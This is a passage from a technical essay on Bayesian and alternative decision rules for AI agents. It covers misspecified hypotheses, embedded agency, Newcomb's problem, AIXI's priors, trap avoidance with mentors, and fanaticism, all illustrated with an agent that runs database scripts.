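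Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy, even in very large classes. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when there are several such hypotheses, the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them.

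*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails have roughly a one-in-three chance of differing by at least 100. If they do, the odds are at least 4¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of one hypothesis, so the agent is almost certain of it even though both are equally wrong. Given enough further tosses, the agent will become almost certain of the other.

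Misspecification is particularly dangerous when an agent estimates the probability of rare events. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) consider an agent that fits a bell curve to its data. Whatever the true distribution, the posterior settles on the bell curve with the correct mean and standard deviation. Under that curve, the probability of a result at least six standard deviations from the mean is about two in a billion. Another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can give it a probability of 1 in 36, which is 14 million times as high. Owhadi and colleagues concede that data would quickly expose such an extreme case. But a distribution with a bell-shaped middle and somewhat fatter tails, which determine how often disasters occur, could go unnoticed for a long time.

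An agent can check its data for signs that its hypothesis class is wrong. If 1% of scripts were destructive, a sample of a hundred would contain five or more destructive scripts only 0.34% of the time, so finding that many should make the designer consider other rates. But Gelman (2020) counts the need for such checks among the holes in Bayesian data analysis, because checking a model destroys the coherence of the inference. An agent that adds the hypothesis that 5% of scripts are destructive after seeing the data is no longer updating its original prior by Bayes' theorem. Most designers would accept this loss of coherence, but a check finds only the errors that show up in the data so far.

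### A coin whose runs double in length

The truth may also be a pattern that none of the agent's hypotheses can describe. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run doubling in length. The agent assumes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads and starts with a uniform prior over that chance. It therefore uses Laplace's rule, the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) from the earlier contractor example.

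After 31 flips, the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails, which lowers that probability to about 1/3 just before a run of 64 heads. The agent's probability of heads never settles, however long it watches.

How much this harms the agent depends on the loss function. Suppose the agent bets $1 at even stakes on whichever side it thinks likelier. It loses on the first 11 of the 32 tails, skips the twelfth flip because it is indifferent, and wins the other 20 bets, for a net gain of $9. In the long run it wins about two-thirds of its bets, more than anyone could expect to win on a fair coin.

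Now suppose that before each flip, a bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The agent will pay any price up to its probability of heads, so the bookmaker charges 22/33, then 22/34, and so on down to 22/64. All 32 tickets are worthless, and the agent loses about $15. Its probabilities are the same as before, but someone who knows the pattern can now choose the terms of the bet.

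This pattern would do little harm to the database agent, because asking is tolerable under both hypotheses. If safe and destructive scripts arrived in runs that doubled in length, the agent's probability that the next one was destructive would stay between 1/3 and 2/3, so it would ask about every script. Compared with an agent that knew the pattern, it would lose an extra 3 on each safe script and 2 on each destructive one.

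### Tempered posteriors

Grünwald and van Ommen studied a case where the posterior doesn't concentrate on the closest hypothesis in a reasonable time. The task is to predict y from x with a polynomial. Each data point comes from one of two sources, chosen by a fair coin flip. The first draws x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to noise centered on zero. The second always gives x = 0 and y = 0. The best prediction is y = 0 everywhere, and the agent's hypothesis class contains it. However, every hypothesis in the class assumes the same amount of noise at every x, so the class is misspecified.

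After 100 data points, the posterior favoured complicated curves that fit the noise. In a version with up to 50 separate input variables, the agent's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis over the first 100 points. The agent recovered with more data, but took much longer when the class allowed up to 100 variables. Grünwald and van Ommen think that with unlimited variables it might never recover, though their simulations can't prove this. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that a posterior can fail permanently in a more artificial classification problem.

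The exact points at x = 0 cause the problem. No single hypothesis can predict with high confidence there and low confidence elsewhere, but an average of many complicated curves can, if they all pass close to y = 0 at that point. The average has such a low log-loss at x = 0 that the posterior keeps its weight on these curves, even though they predict badly elsewhere. By about the ninetieth point, the average had outpredicted the best single hypothesis by a margin with a probability below e⁻³⁰ (about one in ten trillion) under the agent's own prior. An agent that monitored this margin would know that something was wrong.

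Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior of h ∝ P(h) × P(data | h)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Papamarkou and colleagues' reliability weights are exponents of the same kind. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order and calculates how well a single hypothesis, drawn from the tempered posterior based on the earlier points, would predict the next point on average. It then picks the value with the best total score. Scoring single hypotheses removes the advantage that the average had at x = 0. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the class was correct, it usually did slightly worse than the standard posterior. Choosing η by standard Bayesian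 methods didn't work.

The researchers call their misspecified example "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data behave this way. Cross-validation and other common model selection methods also had severe problems with the same data, so the failure is not limited to Bayesian methods.

Tempering can't help an agent whose closest hypothesis is the wrong one to act on. With η = 0.4, the odds in favour of the 1% hypothesis after 100 scripts are about 8 to 1 instead of 190 to 1, but they still grow without limit as more scripts arrive. The regression example avoids this problem because the polynomial closest in relative entropy also has the lowest squared error. In other problems, a designer would have to check whether the closest hypothesis also leads to the decisions with the lowest loss.

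### How sensitive is the posterior to small errors?

Owhadi and colleagues show that, for problems with finitely many possible outcomes, a nearly correct class of hypotheses gives a nearly correct posterior. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times, and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the unfair coin is about 91%, and a slight error in the number of coins or their fairness hardly changes this.

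For continuous data, arbitrarily small changes to the model and prior can provably move the posterior estimate almost anywhere within its possible range. Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, illustrate this brittleness with four measurements between 0.15 and 0.40. An ordinary analysis estimates the underlying parameter, which lies between 0 and 1, at 0.26. They then alter each hypothesis that puts the parameter below 0.99 by cutting a tiny notch in its probability curve at each of the four measurements, so that those values become impossible. The curves hardly change overall, but the data now rule out every hypothesis below 0.99. The estimate jumps to nearly 1, even though four measurements this low have a probability of about 10⁻³⁸ when the parameter is 0.99.

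Wallstrom and Higdon object that nobody could cut the notches before seeing the data, and nobody would find such a model plausible afterwards. Owhadi and colleagues answer that analyses of robustness always look for the worst prior given the data, so this objection would rule out that whole way of testing a model. They also argue that the instability comes from learning itself. In one example, the quantity of interest is the chance that a measurement exceeds 3/4, and no permitted prior puts it above 1/2 before the data arrive. They then require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. For very precise measurements, the highest possible posterior estimate is

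1 / (1 + 1/α²)

With α = 1, all hypotheses give the data the same probability, so the estimate stays at or below 1/2 and the agent learns nothing. That limit rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and to 0.99 with α = 10. Evidence can change an agent's beliefs only if its hypotheses give that evidence different probabilities, but those differences can also mislead an agent with a badly chosen prior.

In *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), the statistician Larry Wasserman considered these challenges unanswered. Wallstrom and Higdon's reply seems sufficient for a designer who fixes the model before the data arrive, because the extreme results require a model that fits the data's exact location. The database agent also has only a few possible outcomes to predict, and for such an agent a missing hypothesis is a more serious danger than a notch.

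### Environments that contain the agent

Designers can fix some of these failures by adding hypotheses, such as unequal noise or a 5% rate of destructive scripts. But an agent that is part of the world it models can't list every possibility. Researchers call this situation embedded agency.

One obstacle is self-reference. A complete hypothesis about the company's systems has to include the agent, since its actions affect them. A program can contain a copy of its own code, so the agent can describe itself, but prediction is harder. Suppose a contractor has a copy of the agent and sends a destructive script if the copy would run it without asking, and a safe one otherwise. To predict the next script, the agent has to know its own decision, which depends on that prediction. If it predicts a safe script and so runs it, the script is destructive, and if it predicts a destructive script and so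 asks, the script is safe. Any definite prediction is therefore wrong if the agent bases its decision on it.

Limited computation is another reason that every hypothesis an agent holds may be false. An agent that averages over a list of hypotheses needs more computation than any one of them, so a world that contains the agent is more complex than every hypothesis on its list. Kosoy made the related point on the AXRP podcast that Bayesian agents dogmatically assign probability 1 to the world being simple to compute.

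Limited computation also restricts what the agent can infer from facts it already has. An agent with the full code of a script and an exact copy of the database has all the information that determines whether the script deletes records, but it may not have worked out the answer. This is called logical uncertainty. The standard theory cannot represent it, because the probability axioms require every logical consequence of the agent's knowledge to have a probability of 1. An agent that gives a probability of 0.1 to some distant digit of π being 7 violates these axioms. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can guarantee a profit from this agent, but the agent would need to do unlimited arithmetic to avoid every such loss.

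The agent may also have to act among others who model it. Aryal and colleagues mention drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will behave and users who adapt to a recommendation system. Hypotheses in which the environment responds only to the agent's actions omit this modeling, as Bob's hypotheses did when Omega predicted his bets.

### A predictor and two boxes

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for an agent whose policy affects its environment. A transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains either $10 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and has left it empty otherwise. Aryal and colleagues used these payoffs:

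| Choice | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Let α be the predictor's accuracy. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10α on average. An agent that always two-boxes gets 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α. One-boxing is therefore better when 20α > 11, which means an accuracy above 55%. An agent may also choose at random, one-boxing with probability p. Its average payoff is then

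11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

which increases steadily with p above 55% and decreases below it, so randomising never helps. At an accuracy of 90%, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing is worth $2.

The infra-Bayesian agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested. However, it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and its credal set made no difference. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and accounted for the predictor's response to each. A Bayesian agent with the same information could make the same comparison. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes, so it takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed. An agent using evidential decision theory treats its choice as evidence about the contents and takes only one box when the predictor is accurate enough.

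An agent that learns from rewards fares worse. In the model of the same experiment, the predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing but not which way the agent's random draw will go, so for any p, two-boxing earns exactly $1 more on average than one-boxing. A learner that records the average reward of each action will two-box more often as a result, and the predictor will then leave the opaque box empty more often. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the learner moves from a policy worth $9 to one worth $2, even though each step looked like an improvement.

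James Bell and colleagues analysed this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). According to Aryal and colleagues, the paper showed that learners of this kind can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if no other action looks better once the agent is following it. Here two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. In some other environments, learners may never converge to the best policy. In Death in Damascus, for example, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where it expects to find him. Whichever city the traveller starts to favour becomes more dangerous, so he does best to choose unpredictably.

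### Hypotheses about whole universes

Bayesians can respond to these problems by enlarging the hypothesis class. A small prior weight on the true hypothesis is enough in the long run. If the agent with the 1% and 20% hypotheses also considered a 5% rate, with a thousandth of the prior weight of the 1% hypothesis, the 5% hypothesis would typically overtake the 1% hypothesis after about 170 scripts. But a designer can't simply add "something else" to the list, because a hypothesis has to assign the observations a probability before Bayes' theorem can raise or lower its weight.

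AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has hypotheses covering every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives more weight to those with shorter programs. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses.

Reflective oracles remove this obstacle in theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may use the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly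 1/2. If it answers each way half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. A randomised prediction can resolve the case of the contractor with a copy of the agent in the same way.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on both ideas. In the paper, an "embedded Bayesian agent" holds hypotheses that each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe, and its own behaviour can be evidence about other agents.

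This matters most when agents resemble one another. Suppose two AI systems each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let c be the agent's probability that the other system is a copy that will choose as it does. If the other system is not a copy, the agent expects it to cooperate half the time, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then has an expected value of 1.5 + 1.5c and defecting has 3 − 2c, so an agent that treats its own choice as evidence cooperates when c is above 3/7, or about 43%. In classical game theory, each player treats the other's choice as independent of its own and defects at any value of c.

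A prior that gives more weight to simpler universes also gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble each other. A universe that runs the same million-bit program twice takes only slightly more bits to describe than one that runs it once. A second, unrelated program of the same length could add another million bits, each of which halves the prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such a prior always expects some connection between its own policy and its environment.

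Meulemans and colleagues' main result about behaviour assumes a grain of truth, which means that each agent's hypothesis class contains the universe it inhabits. Under that assumption, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, and their behaviour approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a nearly best response to its own beliefs. They then use reflective oracles to construct a class that satisfies the assumption and includes every computable universe.

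The repair works for ideal agents that have an oracle no computer can implement. Even for them, the evidence corrects only beliefs about what actually happens. An agent that always cooperates may never find out what the other agent would have done if it had defected. If the agent became certain that it would cooperate, it couldn't evaluate defection by conditioning on defecting, because Bayes' theorem leaves probabilities undefined when the event conditioned on has probability zero.

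### Complete or partial hypotheses

A credal set avoids some of these requirements. The earlier partial model, in which the contractor's scripts never touch the backups, can be true even if the contractor is studying the agent. A complete hypothesis would also have to describe how the contractor studies it.

An agent with a credal set can still hold only false hypotheses. Hansen and Sargent distinguish ambiguity, which is not knowing what weights to give a list of models, from misspecification, which is not knowing how the models themselves are flawed. A set of weights over two models addresses only ambiguity, though it can help with misspecification by accident. An agent that guards against every rate between 1% and 20% asks about each script, which is the better action when the true rate is 5%. It also asks when the true rate is 2%, where asking has an expected loss of 3.18 and running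 the scripts has an expected loss of only 2. A Bayesian with the original two hypotheses does worse than this agent at 5% and better at 2%.

Aryal and colleagues present their agent as an answer to misspecification, but their experiments don't settle whether it is one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knew the environment completely. In the trap bandit, the Bayesian agents that did badly had a wrong prior, but their hypothesis class was not misspecified.

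A fairer experiment would use an environment that none of the agents can model fully but that has some stable feature they can all represent. For example, the scripts could come from another learning system that adapts to the agent but never touches the backups. The infra-Bayesian agent would compete on an equal computing budget with several Bayesian agents, including one with a tempered posterior and one whose hypotheses let the environment respond to its policy. Total losses would need to be compared across many such environments. If the infra-Bayesian agent did better in most of them, that would be strong evidence for partial hypotheses. If it did better only in the worst few, the choice of agent would depend on how often a designer expects to encounter environments like those.

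The Bayesian position would also be much stronger if someone proved a limit on the extra loss from acting on a misspecified posterior, based on how well the best hypothesis in the class performs at the task itself. The proof would have to apply to an agent that a real computer can run. Supporters of credal sets already have regret bounds that don't require a complete true hypothesis, but they would need an efficient algorithm with similar bounds, because Appel and Kosoy's is too slow for practical use.

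## Irreversible mistakes and the choice of prior

An agent whose hypothesis class contains the truth can still act badly forever. The guarantees for such an agent cover only the observations it receives, which depend on its actions. A bad prior may stop the agent from taking the one action that would show that the prior is wrong. If the agent takes that action and it leads into a trap, the agent learns the truth too late to use it.

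### An untried action

Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. An untried action either gives 0.6 per step forever or, with prior probability q, leads into a trap that gives 0 forever. Its expected reward is 0.6(1 − q) per step, which exceeds 0.5 only if q is below 1/6. At q = 0.2 the expected reward is 0.48, so the Bayes-optimal agent keeps to the familiar action. Both hypotheses predict the same reward of 0.5 for that action, so q stays at 0.2 and the agent never learns whether the untried action leads to the trap.

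A second agent with q = 0.1 tries the action at once. The first agent never sees what the second one sees, so experience will not bring them into agreement the way it did for the two companies that saw the same data about a contractor.

Patience doesn't change the threshold of 1/6, since both the gain and the damage last forever. But if the agent could go back to the familiar action after one bad step, then with a discount factor of 0.99, trying the new action would be worth 0.6(1 − q) + 0.99 × 0.5q, and the agent would try it at any q up to about 95%. A reliable backup lets the database agent recover from a mistake in this way.

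A Bayes-optimal agent can also give up on an action that carries no danger. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on or, with prior probability 1/2, gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will give 0 forever is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never makes one. If the action starts to give 1 at step 150, the agent misses half the available reward from then on.

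### AIXI and its programming language

One way to try to avoid a bad prior is to give some weight to every possibility. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, does this for every computable environment. Its prior weight for an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though others may do better in particular environments.

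The length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for prediction, because changing the language adds only a constant to the number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of language can greatly affect AIXI's actions.

Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy π, such as declining every script, and any universal mixture ξ, which is an average over all computable environments. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. Finally, they construct a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) They call this a dogmatic prior.

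While the agent follows π, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from π is worth at most

ε / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from π leads into a trap, so departing is worth less than 0.01 to it. It therefore follows π as long as π's expected average reward under ξ is above 0.01. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets one bit in three right. The agent will keep following π, although guessing at random would get half of them right.

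The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, at least 1/200 of what it had before. By the earlier bound, this adds at most 7.6 bits to a predictor's total log-loss. But an agent that acts on the same prior may lose most of the available reward at every step.

This undermines several claims about AIXI's optimality. The Legg–Hutter intelligence score of a policy is its expected reward under a universal prior, and AIXI has the highest score if the score and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

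Admissibility doesn't help either, because every policy π is admissible in the class of all computable environments. If another policy first acts differently from π after some history, there is a computable environment that produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good as π in every computable environment.

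Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic prior unnatural. Its existence doesn't imply that an ordinary prior would make an agent as rigid, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. A designer could require that the chosen language be easy to translate into a reference language, but would then have to choose that reference language. The example with q = 0.2 also doesn't depend on a contrived prior.

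The dogmatic prior works because the agent cannot rule out traps. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter note that if the class contains only such environments, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best one.

### Curiosity and survival

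A designer could instead make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The usual aim is strong asymptotic optimality, meaning that in every computable environment the agent's expected future reward approaches the best attainable from its current position. Leike and Hutter listed this as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves it if its planning horizon is bounded. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more.

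Falling into a trap doesn't violate the definition, because the definition only requires an agent to do as well as it can "from its current position". An agent in a trap where the reward is 0 whatever it does already meets that requirement.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that must become optimal in every computable environment will meet the traps in its own. For any behaviour the agent has tried only a limited number of times, there is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent cannot ignore this possibility, so it tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most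 about 0.004% after 1,000.

The theorem states that an asymptotically optimal agent is certain to be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, but the result holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. One of the researchers had wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

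In this light, Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. It has the same long-run guarantees as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

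Even with a mentor, small risks add up over many steps, as they did with the exploding bandit. The usual regret guarantees are therefore too weak, since they ensure that average regret shrinks but let total regret keep growing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead aims for total regret that approaches zero as the planned number of steps increases.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the paper's algorithm can bring both its regret and its rate of asking for help towards zero.

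A deliberately pessimistic prior can also make an agent cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent whose prior allows for a reward of −L, even though the rewards in its environment lie between 0 and 1. Suppose familiar behaviour yields 0.9, and a new plan would yield either 1 or, with probability p, the lowest reward the agent thinks possible. The agent adopts the plan for any p below 10% if that lowest reward is 0, but only for p below 0.1% if it is −99.

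This is the same kind of fear that a dogmatic prior relies on, but here trusted mentors introduce the agent to new behaviour. They take over at random times, less and less often, and whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor, and that its own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event unless a mentor has triggered it before. Like the earlier pessimistic agent with a mentor, it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

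### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI's prior also includes programs that may stop producing output, and this affects how AIXI treats danger. Such a program might produce one observation with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.2. No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs, so AIXI's own probabilities for the next observation can also add up to less than 1. Researchers call this shortfall semimeasure loss.

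Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying. They show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0. An agent with positive rewards therefore avoids certain death. If the designer subtracts a constant so that all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment seeks death, because 0 is now the highest reward available. In an ordinary decision problem, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which choice is best.

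Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls to zero on the path it actually follows, whatever the true risk, because each step it survives is evidence for the hypotheses that predicted survival. It may still be convinced that actions it hasn't tried are deadly.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The mixture then represents a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that works when probabilities aren't additive. Here it equals the policy's lowest expected value over the set.

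If the possible rewards are 0 and some positive numbers, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, so interpreting what the hypotheses leave open as death or as ignorance leads to the same choices. Standard AIXI therefore already acts as if it assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open. The two interpretations can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t).

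| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Value if stopping means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Under the ignorance reading, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, the lowest possible, so the agent prefers action 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to an agent's real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. A designer could instead rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, which would ignore the hypotheses that have stopped predicting.

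### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

An agent's choice can also depend on a hypothesis that its prior treats as almost impossible. At p = 0.01, running the script has an expected loss of 1 and asking has an expected loss of 3.09. If the agent also assigns a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that running the script causes a loss of M, it asks once M exceeds about 2 billion, and what it has learned about ordinary losses from ten thousand logged scripts no longer determines its choice. If the probability were one in a trillion, M would have to exceed about 2 trillion, but ten thousand logged scripts are too few to distinguish between the two probabilities.

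If losses are unbounded, the expected loss may not be finite. For example, if the nth hypothesis has a probability of 2^(−n) and a loss of 3^n, each term of the sum is 1.5 times the one before, so the expected loss is infinite. A simplicity prior doesn't prevent this, because a short program can describe an enormous number.

Philosophers call the willingness to let such possibilities decide "fanaticism". Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it for disasters as well as gains. In the case of disasters, it is the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Fanaticism is difficult to avoid. Suppose an agent starts with a guaranteed gain and can repeatedly exchange what it has for 99% of the previous chance of a vastly larger gain. If every exchange is an improvement, then after 2,000 exchanges the agent has given up a guaranteed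 gain for about a two-in-a-billion chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, conclude that every theory must accept this result ("recklessness"), allow refusing an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk ("timidity"), or reject transitivity.

The timid option is to bound losses. If no loss can exceed a million, a one-in-a-billion hypothesis adds at most 0.001 to any expected loss. But the agent then treats all losses above the limit as equal, so it prefers a 99.9% chance of losing a billion to a certain loss of a million. Bounds also don't protect against a dogmatic prior, which makes the trap highly probable even though all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

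Another remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The result then depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. A thousand separate ways to lose the records, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to a risk of 0.1%, but an agent with a threshold of one in 100,000 ignores them all. Ignored risks also accumulate over repeated steps. An agent that ignores a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps has a 63% chance of disaster.

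Worst-case rules are even more sensitive to improbable hypotheses than expected loss is, as the urgent security fix example showed. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) finds the same weakness in both rules when an agent is unsure which ethical theory is true. Averages that leave out the extremes reduce this weakness, and choosing by the median eliminates it. But the median loss from running the script is 0 whenever p is below 1/2, so an agent that chose by the median would run it at p = 0.4, for an expected loss of 40.

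*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a rule based on stochastic dominance, which rejects an option only if another is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some. In the script example at p = 0.01, this rule alone rejects neither running nor asking, because running is more likely to cause no loss and asking is certain to keep the loss to 12 or less.

Every remedy has drawbacks, but a designer can often estimate the largest realistic loss. If an agent's permissions cover one company's database, a bound on losses based on the value of that database has little downside. The bound becomes harder to justify as the agent gains access to more systems.

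### How each rule handles a trap

The example with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 separates the main positions clearly:

| Rule | When the agent tries the new action |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | If q is below 1/6 |
| Minimax | Never |
| Minimax regret | With probability 1/6, whatever q is |
| Shortlist of plausible hypotheses, α below 1/2 | If q is below α |
| Thompson sampling | Sooner or later, for any q below 1 |
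| Pessimism with a mentor | In general, only after the mentor has tried it |

Minimax regret randomises here because both mistakes carry regret, 0.1 for missing a good action and 0.5 for entering the trap. Thompson sampling keeps drawing hypotheses until it draws the one without the trap, then acts on that hypothesis without having seen any evidence of the trap. At q = 0.2, it ends up in the trap 20% of the time.

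A shortlist with α = 0.05 makes the agent refuse at q = 0.1, even though trying is worth 0.54 and refusing is worth 0.5. Refusing is the better choice only if the designer's q is too low. If the true q were 0.3, for example, trying would be worth 0.42. With α above 1/6, the shortlist again makes the agent bolder than averaging does.

The choice between these rules depends on how often actions that look like the one in question are traps. An untried action that would gain g, or lose ℓ in a trap, is worth trying if the probability of a trap, q, is below g/(g + ℓ). If g is 0.1 and ℓ is 1,000, the threshold is about one in 10,000, far below the 4% in the trap-bandit experiment. Showing with 95% confidence that traps are rarer than that would require about 30,000 trials without one. An agent that ran these trials itself would be taking the risk it was trying to measure, so they would have to come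 from copies of the database, records of other systems or a mentor's past work. They would be valid evidence only if a trap in the real system would also show up in those sources.

Designers could also check their own estimates by testing, in a sandbox, the untried actions to which they had assigned a 0.1% chance of irreversible damage and counting how many caused it. If about one in a thousand did, a Bayes-optimal agent with those estimates would lose least on average. If the true rate were one in fifty, a rule that guards against probabilities well above the estimate would have done better wherever the possible damage far exceeded the gain.

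## Whether language-model agents hold and use beliefs as the theory requires

If the agent is a language model, the 0.1% that a designer checks in a sandbox may be a number that the model wrote. That number can be unreliable in three separate ways, because it may lack any of these properties:

- Calibration. Of all the scripts to which the model gives a 1% chance of being destructive, about 1% are destructive.
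- Updating. When evidence arrives, the model changes its probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires.
- Use. The model takes the action with the lowest expected loss under its own probabilities.

One in a hundred scripts in the company's log is destructive, so a model that always gives a probability of 1% is calibrated even if it doesn't use the scanner's output. A model that gives 1/12 after an alarm has updated correctly. But if it then runs the script, even though asking first has a lower expected loss, it hasn't used that probability to decide what to do.

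### How training can produce Bayesian prediction

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text and score its predictions by log-loss. Suppose the training text includes the records of many contractors, whose rates of destructive scripts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Among the records that begin with two destructive scripts out of ten, the eleventh is destructive 25% of the time, which matches the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) for s destructive scripts out of n. Predicting 25% for these records gives the lowest average log-loss. A model with the lowest possible log-loss therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with a uniform prior, even though nobody gave it a prior or taught it Bayes' theorem.

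*Everything Is Prediction* describes the general case, in which each training document follows some hidden concept z. The best prediction is then

P(next | text so far) = Σ_z P(next | z, text so far) P(z | text so far)

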